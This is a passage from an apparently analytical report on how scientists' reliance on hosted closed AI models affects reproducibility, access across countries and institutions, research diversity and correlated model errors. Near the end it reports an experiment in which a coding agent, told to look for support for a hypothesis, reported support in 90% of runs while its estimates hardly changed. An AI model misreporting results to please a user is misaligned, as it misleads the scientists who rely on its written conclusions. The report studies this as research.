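The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which campaigns for access to platform data, later surveyed 167 researchers. Reuters reported in November 2023 that 30 of their projects had been cancelled, 47 had stalled and 27 had moved to other platforms, while another 47 were continuing. The survey shows that the cutoff disrupted at least 104 projects, but not what share of all Twitter research was affected, because researchers who had lost a project had more reason to answer.

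The cutoff also made finished studies harder to reproduce. Twitter's rules had generally discouraged researchers from publishing large collections of tweets, so many had shared only lists of identification numbers, which other teams could use to download the text. Afterwards, anyone who had saved the text could still analyse it, but the numbers alone were of little use to a team that could not pay. The European Union's Digital Services Act now requires very large platforms to give qualifying researchers access to public data, but this right does not extend to most hosted AI models.

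### What was hidden and who had control

| Case | What outsiders could not fully see | Who could cut access | Did an old copy keep working? | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Comparisons with rival programs | The company | Yes | Rival programs using the published methods |
| MATLAB at Harbin | Core code | The US government, through MathWorks | Only if it did not need a licence check from MathWorks | Free substitutes and a Chinese replacement |
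| Installed statistics packages and Excel | Code | The vendor, mainly for new sales | Yes, errors included | Tests with known answers |
| Hosted spreadsheets | Code, version and hardware | The host | No | Repeated tests and warnings against use |
| Gene chips | Some probe sequences | The manufacturer, by ending production | Chips could not be reused, but saved readings could | New probe labels and tests on shared samples |
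| Microscope and mass spectrometry files | File structure | The manufacturer, by dropping support | Yes, while the old software ran | Open converters |
| Google Flu Trends | Search terms and details of the model | Google | No, but past estimates remained | Comparison with official figures |
| Twitter data | The full archive, except through the API | Twitter | Saved text did, but lists of numbers did not | Other platforms and legal rights to data |
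| Hosted closed AI models | Weights, training data, hidden prompts and filters | The provider or a government | No, but saved outputs remain | Version records, saved outputs and open-weight models |

### Whether hosted AI is different

Scientists have used closed tools for decades, most successfully when they could check the results without relying on the supplier. Gaussian's competitors could implement its published equations, McCullough could test software on problems with known answers, and the MAQC teams could run identical samples on chips from different makers. Where such checks were missing or came late, mistakes could last for years. This history is therefore a poor argument for trusting closed AI models without similar checks.

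Hosted AI is not different in kind from other hosted services, since services that were not large language models have also changed over time. Hosted spreadsheets changed between two rounds of testing, product updates may have distorted Google Flu Trends, and Jigsaw retrained its toxicity service, Perspective, without keeping old versions available. By contrast, a research team can keep using a downloaded open-weight model for as long as it has suitable hardware, because no licence server can stop the model from starting. The main distinction is therefore between tools that researchers hold and tools that someone else hosts.

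One difference is scale. Far more papers have used closed language models than used Perspective, and the retirement of a single model can now affect studies of newspapers, software and medicine at once. The Twitter cutoff also affected several fields, but only those that studied Twitter posts.

Language models are also much harder to rebuild from a description than earlier software. Two correct programs that solve the same quantum chemistry equations should give nearly the same answer. But if OpenAI published the complete design of GPT-4o without its weights, another company that trained a model to that design would get different weights, and its model would label some articles differently. In 2012, a scientist who distrusted Google Spreadsheet could move the numbers to another program and recover the correct standard deviation, but switching models would give the newspaper team only a second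 set of labels.

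## Surveys and usage data: who can use which model

When a provider hosts a model, scientists lose control of it but don't have to buy the computers that run it. A laboratory with no GPUs can use the same closed model as a rich one if it can pay for its requests and the provider accepts it as a customer. Publication records show how far hosting has evened out access, but not who pays.

### Use by institution

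Dong and colleagues, who counted the retired models used in 74,029 papers in natural language processing, also recorded where the authors worked. They calculated a Gini index for each kind of model. The index is 0 if every institution accounts for an equal share of the use and approaches 1 if one institution accounts for all of it. The index for closed models fell from 0.98 in 2021 to about 0.82 in 2026. Open-weight models with up to 10 billion weights were also at about 0.82 in 2026, but those with more than 70 billion were still at 0.90.

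BERT and similar small models are a better baseline for the index than zero, which is unrealistic because some institutions publish far more papers than others. Nearly any department can afford to run these models, and their index has stayed near 0.81 since 2018. Closed-model use in 2026 is spread almost as evenly as the use of these small models.

The fall from 0.98 is less impressive than it looks. If *k* of *n* institutions share all the use equally and the rest have none, the index is

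1 − k/n

so 20 users among 1,000 institutions give 0.98, even if the other 980 had access and no interest. Few language researchers had much reason to use a closed model in 2021. The index would have fallen as the models became popular, whether or not they became easier to get. Rarity may also explain part of the 0.90 for the largest open-weight models, so that figure is consistent with a hardware barrier but does not measure one.

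The method probably hides some inequality in other ways too. Dong and colleagues split the credit for each paper among its authors and their institutions, and 58% of the papers had authors at more than one institution. If a rich laboratory pays for the API and a poorer partner writes half the paper, the poorer partner still counts as a user. The index also leaves out institutions that published nothing in the field that year, and these may include the ones with the worst access.

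### Use by country

For each year, the team fitted a line relating a country's income per person to the share of its papers that used each kind of model. The results show how much richer countries were, on average, when that share was 10 percentage points higher.

| Year | Countries | Closed models (95% interval) | Open-weight models (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 45 | +21.0% (−0.2 to +46.7) | +33.2% (+1.3 to +75.0) |
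| 2024 | 53 | +26.5% (+11.7 to +43.2) | +20.4% (+6.9 to +35.7) |
| 2025 | 59 | +14.2% (−1.8 to +32.9) | +31.6% (+17.1 to +47.9) |

Dong and colleagues say that closed models correlate least with wealth, and suggest that this is because a paid API needs no local computers. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak because closed models had the stronger association with wealth in 2024 and the intervals overlap in all three years.

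The result for BERT-type models is clearer. In 2025, a 10-percentage-point higher share of a country's papers using these models was associated with 26% lower income per person. There was no significant association in 2023 or 2024. Researchers in poorer countries seem to have kept using these older models while those in richer countries switched to newer ones.

These comparisons leave out many of the countries that matter most, because a country needed the equivalent of ten full papers in a year to be included. In 2025, 50 of the 109 countries in the team's separate analysis of publication output fell below that threshold.

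Individual countries also differ in ways that income does not explain:

| Country or region, 2023–2026 | Closed models | Open-weight models | BERT-type models |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 56.4% | 56.5% | 55.6% |
| China | 55.5% | 68.3% | 51.1% |
| Hong Kong | 61.1% | 74.3% | 44.8% |
| France | 24.9% | 33.8% | 61.1% |
| India | 32.2% | 38.7% | 68.0% |
| Brazil | 29.0% | 23.4% | 50.5% |
| Bangladesh | 23.7% | 31.4% | 80.3% |
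| Russia | 36.7% | 58.9% | 68.5% |

Researchers in France used closed models less often than those in Brazil, and hardly more often than those in Bangladesh. Most French laboratories could probably afford an API. Some may have preferred open-weight models, or worked on problems that a small model could handle. A low share of closed-model use is therefore weak evidence of poor access unless researchers also report that they wanted a model and could not get it.

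### Why an API can be easier to afford

Dong and colleagues include a sample budget for a hypothetical study that sends 45,000 short requests to GPT-4o, each with about 60 tokens of input and 10 of output. Its cost of $11.25 matches prices of $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens:

45,000 × (60 × $2.50 + 10 × $10) / 1,000,000 = $11.25

At those prices, the newspaper team could label its 10,000 articles for about $25, assuming 1,000 tokens for each article with its prompt and a single short label in reply, which a department could easily afford. To run a large open-weight model itself, the department would first need several expensive GPUs and someone to maintain them. A big laboratory can spread that cost over dozens of projects, while a small one may have only the newspaper study.

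This advantage comes from hosting, so it also applies to open-weight models that companies host. The publication data do not distinguish these hosted models from ones that researchers ran themselves, so high use of open-weight models in a country does not show that its universities have the hardware to run them.

The same price per token can also lead to different costs across languages. A tokenizer built mainly for English may split the same sentence into several times as many tokens in another language, a problem Dong and colleagues mention, citing Ahia and colleagues (2023). If the newspapers were in a language that needed three times as many tokens, the $25 job would cost about $75. That is still cheap, but a project budgeted at thousands of dollars would also cost three times as much.

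### How much use researchers can afford

A paper counts once in these statistics, however many requests its authors sent. That matters more now that researchers use agents, which can run for hours and make many requests on their own. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Over 250 working days, that comes to $600,000, which is more than the total value of many research grants.

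OpenAI does not pay list prices for its own models, and its staff do unusually computer-heavy work, so the figure doesn't measure what a typical biologist or historian lacks. But it shows how much more a company can use than an academic who pays by the request. Ordinary use is much lighter. According to OpenAI's *AI as a scientific collaborator* (2026), about 1.3 million people a week sent ChatGPT nearly 8.4 million messages on advanced science and mathematics, or between six and seven each. Those users included students, engineers and researchers, and one message is a much smaller unit than a day of work by agents.

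So the Gini index can approach its baseline while the gap in quantity grows. Nearly everyone who publishes in the field may be able to put a closed model in a results table, while only a few groups can run a hundred agents to search for a proof. This also limits who can check results. Anyone with $25 can repeat the newspaper labeling while the model is available, but a group that cannot afford to repeat the proof search cannot find out how often it would succeed.

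### Who pays

In September and early October 2026, the MIT mathematicians Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs, mostly in the United States, for *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026). They asked those with an AI subscription how they paid for it and allowed more than one answer.

| Source of payment | Share of the 181 who answered |
|---|---|
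| Their own money | 62% |
| Department, university or a campus "sandbox" | 23% |
| Adviser or research group | 20% |
| Free access from an AI company | 12% |

About 112 people, or 42% of those surveyed, were paying at least part of the cost themselves. They are among the lowest-paid people in research, and their institutions are mostly in a rich country. The survey spread through department mailing lists and word of mouth, and its organisers warn against treating it as rigorous. People with strong views on AI may have been more likely to answer, so the percentages may not hold for young mathematicians in general.

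Unequal access to computing was one of the concerns most widely shared by respondents who liked AI in mathematics and those who did not. One respondent feared that, if hiring criteria stayed the same, the job market would become a contest between people who could afford the most powerful models and people who couldn't. Aiken (2026) similarly argues that AI could lead science as a whole to reward publication output above other achievements, and that uneven access could concentrate influence in the few groups with resources.

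Some people, though, go without a subscription by choice. Some of the mathematicians avoided AI because they wanted to learn to prove things themselves, and others objected to the companies. One wrote that they would prefer never to use it but felt pressure from competitors who did. Better funding would not help these people, and a free licence might increase the pressure on them.

In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain and found that nearly half used some form of AI every day. Respondents estimated that it saved them almost seven hours a week. The team also examined 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini and found that scientists used AI more than people in most other occupations did. Several of the researchers work for Google.

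If the estimate of seven hours is roughly right, a researcher without AI loses nearly a fifth of a 40-hour week. But the average comes from people with different jobs and different tools, so it does not show what a scientist would lose by using a free model instead of a paid one.

Older surveys are useful mainly as a starting point. *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence in Research*, a summary of work by Chugunova and colleagues, reports that 44% of 6,215 researchers at Germany's Max Planck and Fraunhofer societies had used AI tools at least a few times by June 2024. According to The Decoder, an Elsevier survey a few months earlier found that 31% of 2,999 researchers and clinicians in 123 countries used AI for work. The percentages do not show that German institutes were ahead, because the German survey asked about ever using AI, while Elsevier's asked about using it for work.

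Low- and middle-income countries are nearly missing from this evidence. Apart from the Elsevier survey, which is almost three years old, only the survey of mathematicians names such a country in its sample, and that country is India. A worldwide average cannot show whether a researcher in Dhaka has a usable payment card, a reliable internet connection or a supervisor with a budget. Publication data partly fill this gap, and they suggest that researchers in Bangladesh relied much more on older models than researchers in the United States did.

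### Nationality and place

Researchers who can afford a model may still be refused access because of where they work. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has listed China, Hong Kong, Russia or Iran as a supported location, and OpenAI began blocking API traffic from unsupported locations in July 2024. Yet more than half of the Chinese papers in Dong and colleagues' data used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and the share for Hong Kong was higher than for the United States.

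This could be because a co-author abroad made the requests, or because a cloud company or reseller passed them on. The data do not show which route was most common. Researchers who use an unofficial reseller risk getting a different model from the one they requested, and they may also be reluctant to report the route in the paper. Geographic limits can therefore make results harder to check even when they do not stop the research.

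The limits may also have pushed some researchers towards models they can download. The share of papers using open-weight models was higher than the share using closed ones by 22 percentage points in Russia and 13 in China, while the two shares were almost equal in the United States. Iran is an exception, with 44.7% of papers using open-weight models and 43.4% using closed ones. China also produces many of the best open-weight models, so its researchers might prefer them even without the limits.

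Countries that providers do serve began to worry in June 2026, when the US export order led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5. On 7 July the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee warned in *Science diplomacy* (2026) that Britain might not be able to rely even on its allies for technology. Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026) reports that the committee called for an overall plan for technological sovereignty and criticised ministers for having no coherent framework. On 9 July the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, told MPs that the order had proved "there is actually a kill switch", according to a transcript in Beyond the Vote's *Science, innovation and technology Committee* (2026).

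The order showed that a foreign government could end British scientists' access within hours. It is weaker evidence that Britain was worse off than the United States, because Anthropic disabled Fable 5 for Americans too, and the model was available everywhere again before the committee published. US organisations did have an advantage with the stronger Mythos models, both when access resumed and in the biology programme Anthropic launched in September.

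The committee had begun its inquiry in April 2025, more than a year before the order, and chose health, quantum technology and space as its main subjects. It reasonably inferred its warning about AI from one episode, but did not measure how many British projects had stopped. Pinsent Masons' *Tech sovereignty* explains that the committee wanted the government to say how it would balance domestic capability against dependence on trusted partners. Ministers had resisted publishing a list of priorities because it could reveal weaknesses to hostile states. The committee replied that Russia and China probably knew the priorities already, while British companies did not.

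The government's defence was that it already had privileged access. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords on 16 June that Britain's AI Security Institute had been one of only a handful of organisations to use Mythos and Fable before release. That access helps the institute test the models for danger, but it doesn't help researchers elsewhere who lose a model halfway through a project.

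### Programmes that pay for access

A campus licence is the simplest way to provide AI models so that students don't have to buy their own access. In 2025 California State University agreed to give more than 500,000 students and staff a version of ChatGPT for about $17 million over 18 months, or less than $2 per person per month. The deal shows that a large buyer can get very broad access at a low price. But an average of $2 a month would not pay for much use of AI agents, and the university has to negotiate again when the contract ends.

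Among the mathematicians Brandenberger and colleagues surveyed, only 23% of subscribers had department or university support, so campus licences had not replaced personal spending. Some subscribers may have had a campus licence but bought a stronger model themselves. A "sandbox", which usually gives staff and students one secure interface to models from several companies, makes it easier to change supplier. But the companies still decide when to change or withdraw each model, so neither a campus licence nor a sandbox reduces dependence on them.

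Provider schemes have the same limit, and they also let the provider choose who benefits. Anthropic's 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions for scientists would be valuable to people now paying out of pocket, but they are few compared with the 1.3 million weekly ChatGPT users who ask about advanced science. Google tested the tools in its *Gemini for Science* with selected partners and promised access to more organisations later. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) acknowledges that scientists need new ways to access agents.

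A company can also stop giving researchers free or special access. OpenAI's special access to Codex for researchers lasted only about ten months. Free credits also put researchers who study the company's models in an awkward position, since they might lose the next grant of credits if they publish a critical paper. Written rules that bar providers from considering past findings when awarding credits would reduce that pressure, but researchers would still depend on the provider's budget.

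The US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) combines both approaches. The National Science Foundation launched it as a pilot in January 2024 to give researchers and teachers at US institutions computing time, data and access to models. Companies donated some of these resources. OpenAI pledged up to $1 million in model credits for work on safety and social effects, and Anthropic offered API access to ten researchers working on climate change. At $2,400 per researcher per working day, $1 million would support ten researchers for about eight weeks. The same amount would pay for nearly 40,000 small labelling jobs like the newspaper study.

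The computing time does more for independence than the credits do, because a team that wins time on a public supercomputer can run an open-weight model there, record the exact version and leave instructions that others can follow. By 2025 the pilot had supported several hundred research teams. That number is a useful measure of reach, but it does not show whether the teams could have done the same research without the pilot. Applicants also compete for limited time, and researchers based abroad cannot apply on their own.

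### Services that run open models

Some universities and national centres run open-weight models for their own researchers, who then don't need an outside provider. GWDG, a computing centre shared by the University of Göttingen and the Max Planck Society, launched such a service, Chat AI, in 2024. The National Deep Inference Fabric and eDIF also give researchers access to a model's internal states.

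These services can also withdraw a model, because a centre with a fixed number of GPUs has to make room for newer ones. Unlike with proprietary models, another centre can then load the same weights and keep running it.

Capacity is a smaller problem for labelling than for agents. Dong and colleagues needed about 90 GPU-hours, including failed runs, to extract models and affiliations from all 74,029 papers with a 31-billion-weight model. A centre running eight GPUs of the same type constantly would have about 70,000 GPU-hours a year, enough for nearly 780 such projects. The same eight GPUs would be too few if every researcher wanted a very large model to work all day.

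Access also depends on who owns the machines. Britain hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%, according to researchers quoted in Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). On those figures, foreign companies or their governments could in principle shut off about 97% of the capacity in Britain. A university that keeps its own copy of an open-weight model could move it to other hardware if any were available.

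The British government is putting £1.6 billion into domestic AI, with £500 million for companies and £1.1 billion for hardware. How much this helps scientists will depend on their access to the hardware. The Oxford researchers want Britain to go further and build advanced models with countries such as Canada, France, Japan and South Korea, in a consortium modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Shared ownership would protect members from US government decisions. But if the consortium kept the weights secret, it would be another closed provider for scientists elsewhere, and members would still need its permission to keep an old version running.

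## Evidence on whether reliance on a few models narrows research

Wider access could make research less independent if scientists everywhere take their advice and measurements from the same few models. Epistemic independence is too broad to measure directly, but researchers have tested parts of it, including whether AI users study fewer topics, whether different models make the same mistakes, and whether closed models limit the questions people can ask. They have done much less to test whether users mistake a model's output for understanding. The evidence of narrower topics and shared mistakes is fairly good, but most of it concerns AI or language models in general and would apply even if every model were open.

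### Topics

The best-known study of research topics is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues), which *Nature* published in January 2026. It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The team trained a small language model to detect AI use from a paper's title and abstract, and it flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total.

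A second model then gave each paper a position in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. For a batch of papers with positions *p_i* and average position *c*, the team calculated

knowledge extent = max_i ‖p_i − c‖

which is the distance from the centre of the batch to its farthest paper. The median was 4.63% smaller for batches of AI papers than for batches of other papers. AI papers covered less ground in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper also cited each other 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, so there was less of the exchange that usually builds a new field.

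Hao and colleagues write in their abstract that AI adoption "shrinks" the range of topics studied by 4.63%, which goes beyond what they measured. The figure comes from comparing AI papers with other papers, and AI papers are less than 1% of the total. If scientists had written the AI papers in addition to their other work, the range of topics across science as a whole would not have shrunk. Hao and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not fully establish cause and effect. AI papers clustered in topics with plentiful data, and some scientists may have adopted AI because they already worked on those topics.

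The study provides little evidence about companies' models. Support vector machines and principal component analysis, older techniques that researchers can run on their own computers, were among the most common methods in the AI papers it covered. Large language models appear only in the last few years of the data, and the team describes its results for that period as preliminary.

*When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) is a broader study that found a larger difference using a simpler measure. It classified 227 million works from 1960 to 2024, including the social sciences and humanities. In most fields, the five most popular topics had a share about 20 percentage points higher among works that used AI methods than among other works. These are raw percentages, and some of the gap may come from how the database defines topics. If "machine learning in medicine"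 counts as a topic, AI papers will cluster in it by definition. The study also covers all AI methods and does not separate closed models from open ones.

The release of AlphaFold 2's protein predictions provides better causal evidence, and it suggests that AI can broaden research. In July 2021, researchers gained access to hundreds of thousands of predicted protein structures almost overnight. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, compared proteins that had no known structure before the release with proteins that already had one. Basic research on the first group rose by 15 to 40% relative to the second. Early-stage drug development had not yet shifted in the same way.

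The two findings are compatible. If scientists tend to use AI on subjects with plentiful data, a model that supplies missing data can draw them towards neglected subjects. AlphaFold is a specialised model whose predictions anyone can use, so a chatbot that suggests research ideas may not have the same effect.

### Citations

Language models may also narrow research by directing attention to the same papers. Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, using 120 real papers on one machine learning topic. Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each wrote 120 short reviews and position pieces. For each piece, the model saw 30 randomly chosen papers and could cite at most ten. The team kept the real titles and abstracts but invented the authors, shuffled the years and hid the citation counts to keep models from favouring famous work.

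The 12 most cited papers received between 23.3% and 30.2% of the citations, depending on the model, compared with 15.6% if a model had chosen at random. Each model left between 2 and 20 papers uncited, although each paper had appeared about 30 times. Models from different companies agreed with each other almost as much as models from the same company did. Even the best mixture of the eleven models kept 55% of the concentration beyond what random choice would produce.

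Eight human experts did part of the same task, and their combined choices looked random. However, one person completed 41 of the 53 expert exercises, so this is weak evidence of how a whole field would choose. In trial runs without the limit of ten, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and showed no measurable preference.

A scientist who asks a second company's model for references will therefore probably get less variety than they expect. The experiment doesn't show whether the favoured papers were better, or whether authors would accept the suggestions. It also included no open-weight models, so it can't show that private ownership causes the shared preference.

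### Shared errors

Algorithmic monoculture means that many people rely on the same algorithm or on algorithms with shared parts. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved that it can make a group's decisions worse overall even if the shared algorithm is more accurate for each member alone. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) tested whether shared components lead to the same people getting bad outcomes from every decision-maker. Sharing training data reliably made outcomes more alike. Results for large pretrained models were mixed, because the way developers adapted a model also affected the results.

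To see why this matters for science, suppose ten studies test the same claim and each has a 20% chance of reaching the wrong conclusion because of a model's errors. On average, two of the ten will be wrong whether or not the errors are shared. But the chance that most of them are wrong is very different:

| | Independent errors | One fully shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong studies | 2 | 2 |
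| Chance that all ten are right | 11% | 80% |
| Chance that at least six are wrong | 0.6% | 20% |

A reader who goes with the majority of studies will rarely be misled if the studies' errors are independent, but ten agreeing studies that share an error are no more reliable than one.

Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed slightly more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies, so better models may not bring more variety.

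Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expressed the overlap as a number of independent votes. Nine models from seven developers judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human readers. If *k* models have an average error correlation of *r*, their votes are worth about

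k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. When they all agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time.

By the same formula, ten models would also be worth about 2.2 votes. Kohli estimated that ten human readers were worth between 4.0 and 5.8, depending on the set of sentences. People share mistakes too, but less than these models do. These figures don't apply directly to ten published studies, because the studies would usually label different texts. Errors that depend on the wording of a particular sentence might cancel out across studies, but a general bias, such as mistaking slang for hostility, would remain.

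Other tests found similar overlap:

- **Law.** In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.
- **Forecasting.** *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.
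- **Science questions.** *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) gives a more hopeful result. On 130 graduate-level questions, at least one of 52 models was always right, although a user would still have to work out which one. On a set of mathematics problems, every model failed 5.2% of the time.

How much of this agreement is excessive depends on the baseline. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any measurement of excess agreement depends on how independent models are expected to behave, and on which models and questions researchers include. The 33% baseline in Kim and colleagues' study assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to be chosen. If a question has one plausible wrong answer and two implausible ones, people answering independently will often choose the same wrong answer too.

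OpenAI's models appeared in 95% of the natural language processing papers that used a closed model, according to Dong and colleagues' count. This dominance is worrying because two studies that label texts with the same snapshot of a model will share most of its systematic mistakes. But the papers used many different OpenAI models, often alongside other companies' models, so they do not all share one set of errors. Spreading the work among more companies would reduce shared errors less than one might expect, because in Kohli's study, models from the same developer had only slightly more similar errors than models from different ones.

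Switching to open-weight models would not be enough to prevent shared errors, which are a problem of language models in general. Kohli's three most similar pairs of models include two closed pairs, Claude with Gemini and GPT-4o with Claude, and one open-weight pair, Mistral with DeepSeek.

### Questions that closed models rule out

The evidence on which questions researchers can ask has more to do with ownership. In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, a 2025 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles reviewed more than 250 papers that used open models and more than 130 that used closed ones. They sorted the work into eight uses. Five were possible only with access to the model's weights, including compressing a model, combining it with another and continuing its general training. Fine-tuning and examining a model's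 internals mostly needed the weights, because companies' APIs offer only limited versions of both. Only prompting, sending inputs and studying the outputs, did not need the weights, and it was almost the only use in the papers on closed models.

The result of this comparison partly follows from how the team chose its papers. The team included open-model papers only if they used the models in ways that required weights, so all of those papers involved uses that closed models don't allow. The sample is therefore no guide to how varied open-model research is in general. The result for closed models is more informative, although "prompting" covers research on many different questions, from whether a model is safe to whether it can diagnose a disease.

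Contracts can rule out research that is technically possible. For example, Anthropic's ban on using Claude to build competing models may leave an academic unsure whether they can train a small model on Claude's answers. The company's limits on AI research with Fable 5 went further and restricted the help the model gave.

Researchers who test a model for dangerous behaviour can appear to be misusing it. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue researchers who do this work in good faith, and protect them from account suspension. These protections would matter most to independent researchers, who may have no other access to the model. They would not give researchers the weights or stop the company from retiring the model. It is hard to know how much research companies' rules against misuse prevent, because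 abandoned projects produce no papers to count.

### Output and understanding

Scientists could rely too much on AI models even if they had many to choose from and full access to their weights. In *Artificial Intelligence and Illusions of Understanding in Scientific Research* (2024), Lisa Messeri and M. J. Crockett argued that AI tools can lead scientists to believe they understand more than they do. One danger they described is an "illusion of exploratory breadth", in which researchers think they are considering every promising explanation but see only those that suit their tools. They also warned of "monocultures of knowing", in which methods become too similar, and "monocultures of knowers", in which science loses the perspectives of different kinds of people.

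*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) used a simulation to explore the concern about methods. Each simulated team made a series of yes-or-no choices, such as which data to collect or which analysis to run, and the value of one choice could depend on others. Teams could try changes themselves, copy a successful neighbour or ask an AI system for advice on some choices.

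In the simulation, giving every team the same AI advice helped only if teams used it moderately and the AI's part of the problem was largely separate from the rest. Otherwise, teams settled too early on similar strategies and did worse in the long run. Advice tailored to each team's situation worked under a wider range of conditions. The simulation shows how narrowing could happen, but not how often it does. It also gives no reason to expect uniform advice to be safer from an open model than from a closed one.

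An experiment with AI agents found more variety than the monoculture argument might suggest. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 20 times each on a dataset that 73 human teams had already analysed. The task was to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Codex varied its methods about as much as the human teams did, and Claude Code tried nearly three times as many statistical models as Codex. Both produced estimates broadly similar to the human ones. However, the agents could search the web and the human teams' study was already public, so the agents might have shown less variety on a new question.

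When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to look for findings that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs in which it reported support rose from 10% to 90%, but its numerical estimates hardly changed. A scientist who read only the written conclusion could therefore be misled, though checking the estimates might reveal the mismatch.

Neither study measured what a human user understood. A direct test could ask scientists to analyse the same data with or without an AI agent, explain the result, predict what would happen if an assumption changed and rate their confidence. If AI users were more confident but gave worse explanations and predictions, that would support Messeri and Crockett's argument. Running the test with both open and closed models would show whether ownership makes a difference.

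## Tests of version pinning, archiving and statistical correction

A team that keeps using a closed model can still protect its study by pinning the snapshot, saving the inputs and outputs, and reporting what it did. It can also have people label a random sample of the data to measure the model's errors, which is the only one of these steps that can show whether the model's labels were right.

### What pinning fixes, and for how long

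Pinning works well while the snapshot is still running. The reruns of GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on their original snapshots gave averages within about two percentage points of the published ones. But pinning fixes only the model's weights, and the filters and other software around them can still change. Anthropic tells users that if they notice a change in a previously stable model, the most likely cause is an infrastructure update. A team therefore still needs to send the same test items at regular intervals to detect such changes.

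The notice periods come from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. For Google's Gemini API, the figure for preview models comes from a reply to Vu_Thanh_Tung in the forum thread *Gemini 3 Flash Preview support lifecycle*. The recent Gemini API example comes from Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements.

| Service | Stated notice or lifetime | Recent example or restriction |
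|---|---|---|
| Claude API | At least 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5: 60 days |
| OpenAI API | At least 6 months; 3 months for specialised variants; sometimes 2 weeks for previews | GPT-4.1: 3 months |
| Gemini API | At least 2 weeks for previews | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 29 days |
| Google Cloud | Retirement date announced once the next stable version is out | No new users in the last month |
| Microsoft Azure | 18 months from launch | Existing customers only after 12 months |

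Anthropic now gives less notice before it retires a model. An older version of its policy promised at least six months, and Claude Opus 3 got slightly more than that in 2025. Every retirement date the company has announced since December 2025 has come with 60 to 62 days' notice. Its tentative earliest retirement dates are more useful for planning a study. They are usually a year after release, so a team that starts with Claude Opus 5.5 can expect to keep it until at least 22 September 2027.

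Limits on new customers matter for reproducibility because the people checking a study are often new customers. On Azure, the original team may be able to keep using a model for six months after a second team can no longer start using it. On 18 September 2026, Google similarly restricted the Gemini 2.5 models to people who had already used them.

Google has also begun to answer requests for old models with new ones. It released gemini-3.7-flash on 13 August 2026, and by 8 October, 56 days later, it was sending requests for that model to gemini-3.8-flash. According to Releasebot, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 1 December. The Claude API instead returns an error when a request names a retired model, which is better for science because the second team at least learns that it can't reproduce the study. With rerouting, an old script may keep running and return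 labels from a model the first team never used. If those labels show no trend, the second team could wrongly report a failed reproduction.

### Settings that newer models no longer offer

Researchers have often set the temperature to zero to reduce random variation, but many newer models don't allow it. Google deprecated temperature and two related settings, top_p and top_k, in July 2026. Anthropic removed them in October and recommends guiding the model with prompts instead. Whether OpenAI supports such settings depends on the model. A user's post in *Temperature in GPT-5 models* quotes an error message showing that a temperature of 0.1 was not supported, only the default of 1.

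A prompt can't replace these settings, because it changes the scores without controlling how the system draws from them. Repeating each request is a better substitute. In the earlier example, a model at temperature 1 chose the higher-scoring label, "hostile", 73% of the time. Taking the majority of five requests raises that to 87%, and 25 requests raise it to about 99%, but the labelling then costs 25 times as much. Where a provider offers a seed, using it would be cheaper but would not remove all the variation.

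OpenAI is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. It stopped accepting organisations new to fine-tuning in May 2026, and its remaining customers can train new models only until 6 January 2027. A research team that lost a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo classifier in October therefore has little time to train a replacement there, if it still qualifies.

### Preserved weights

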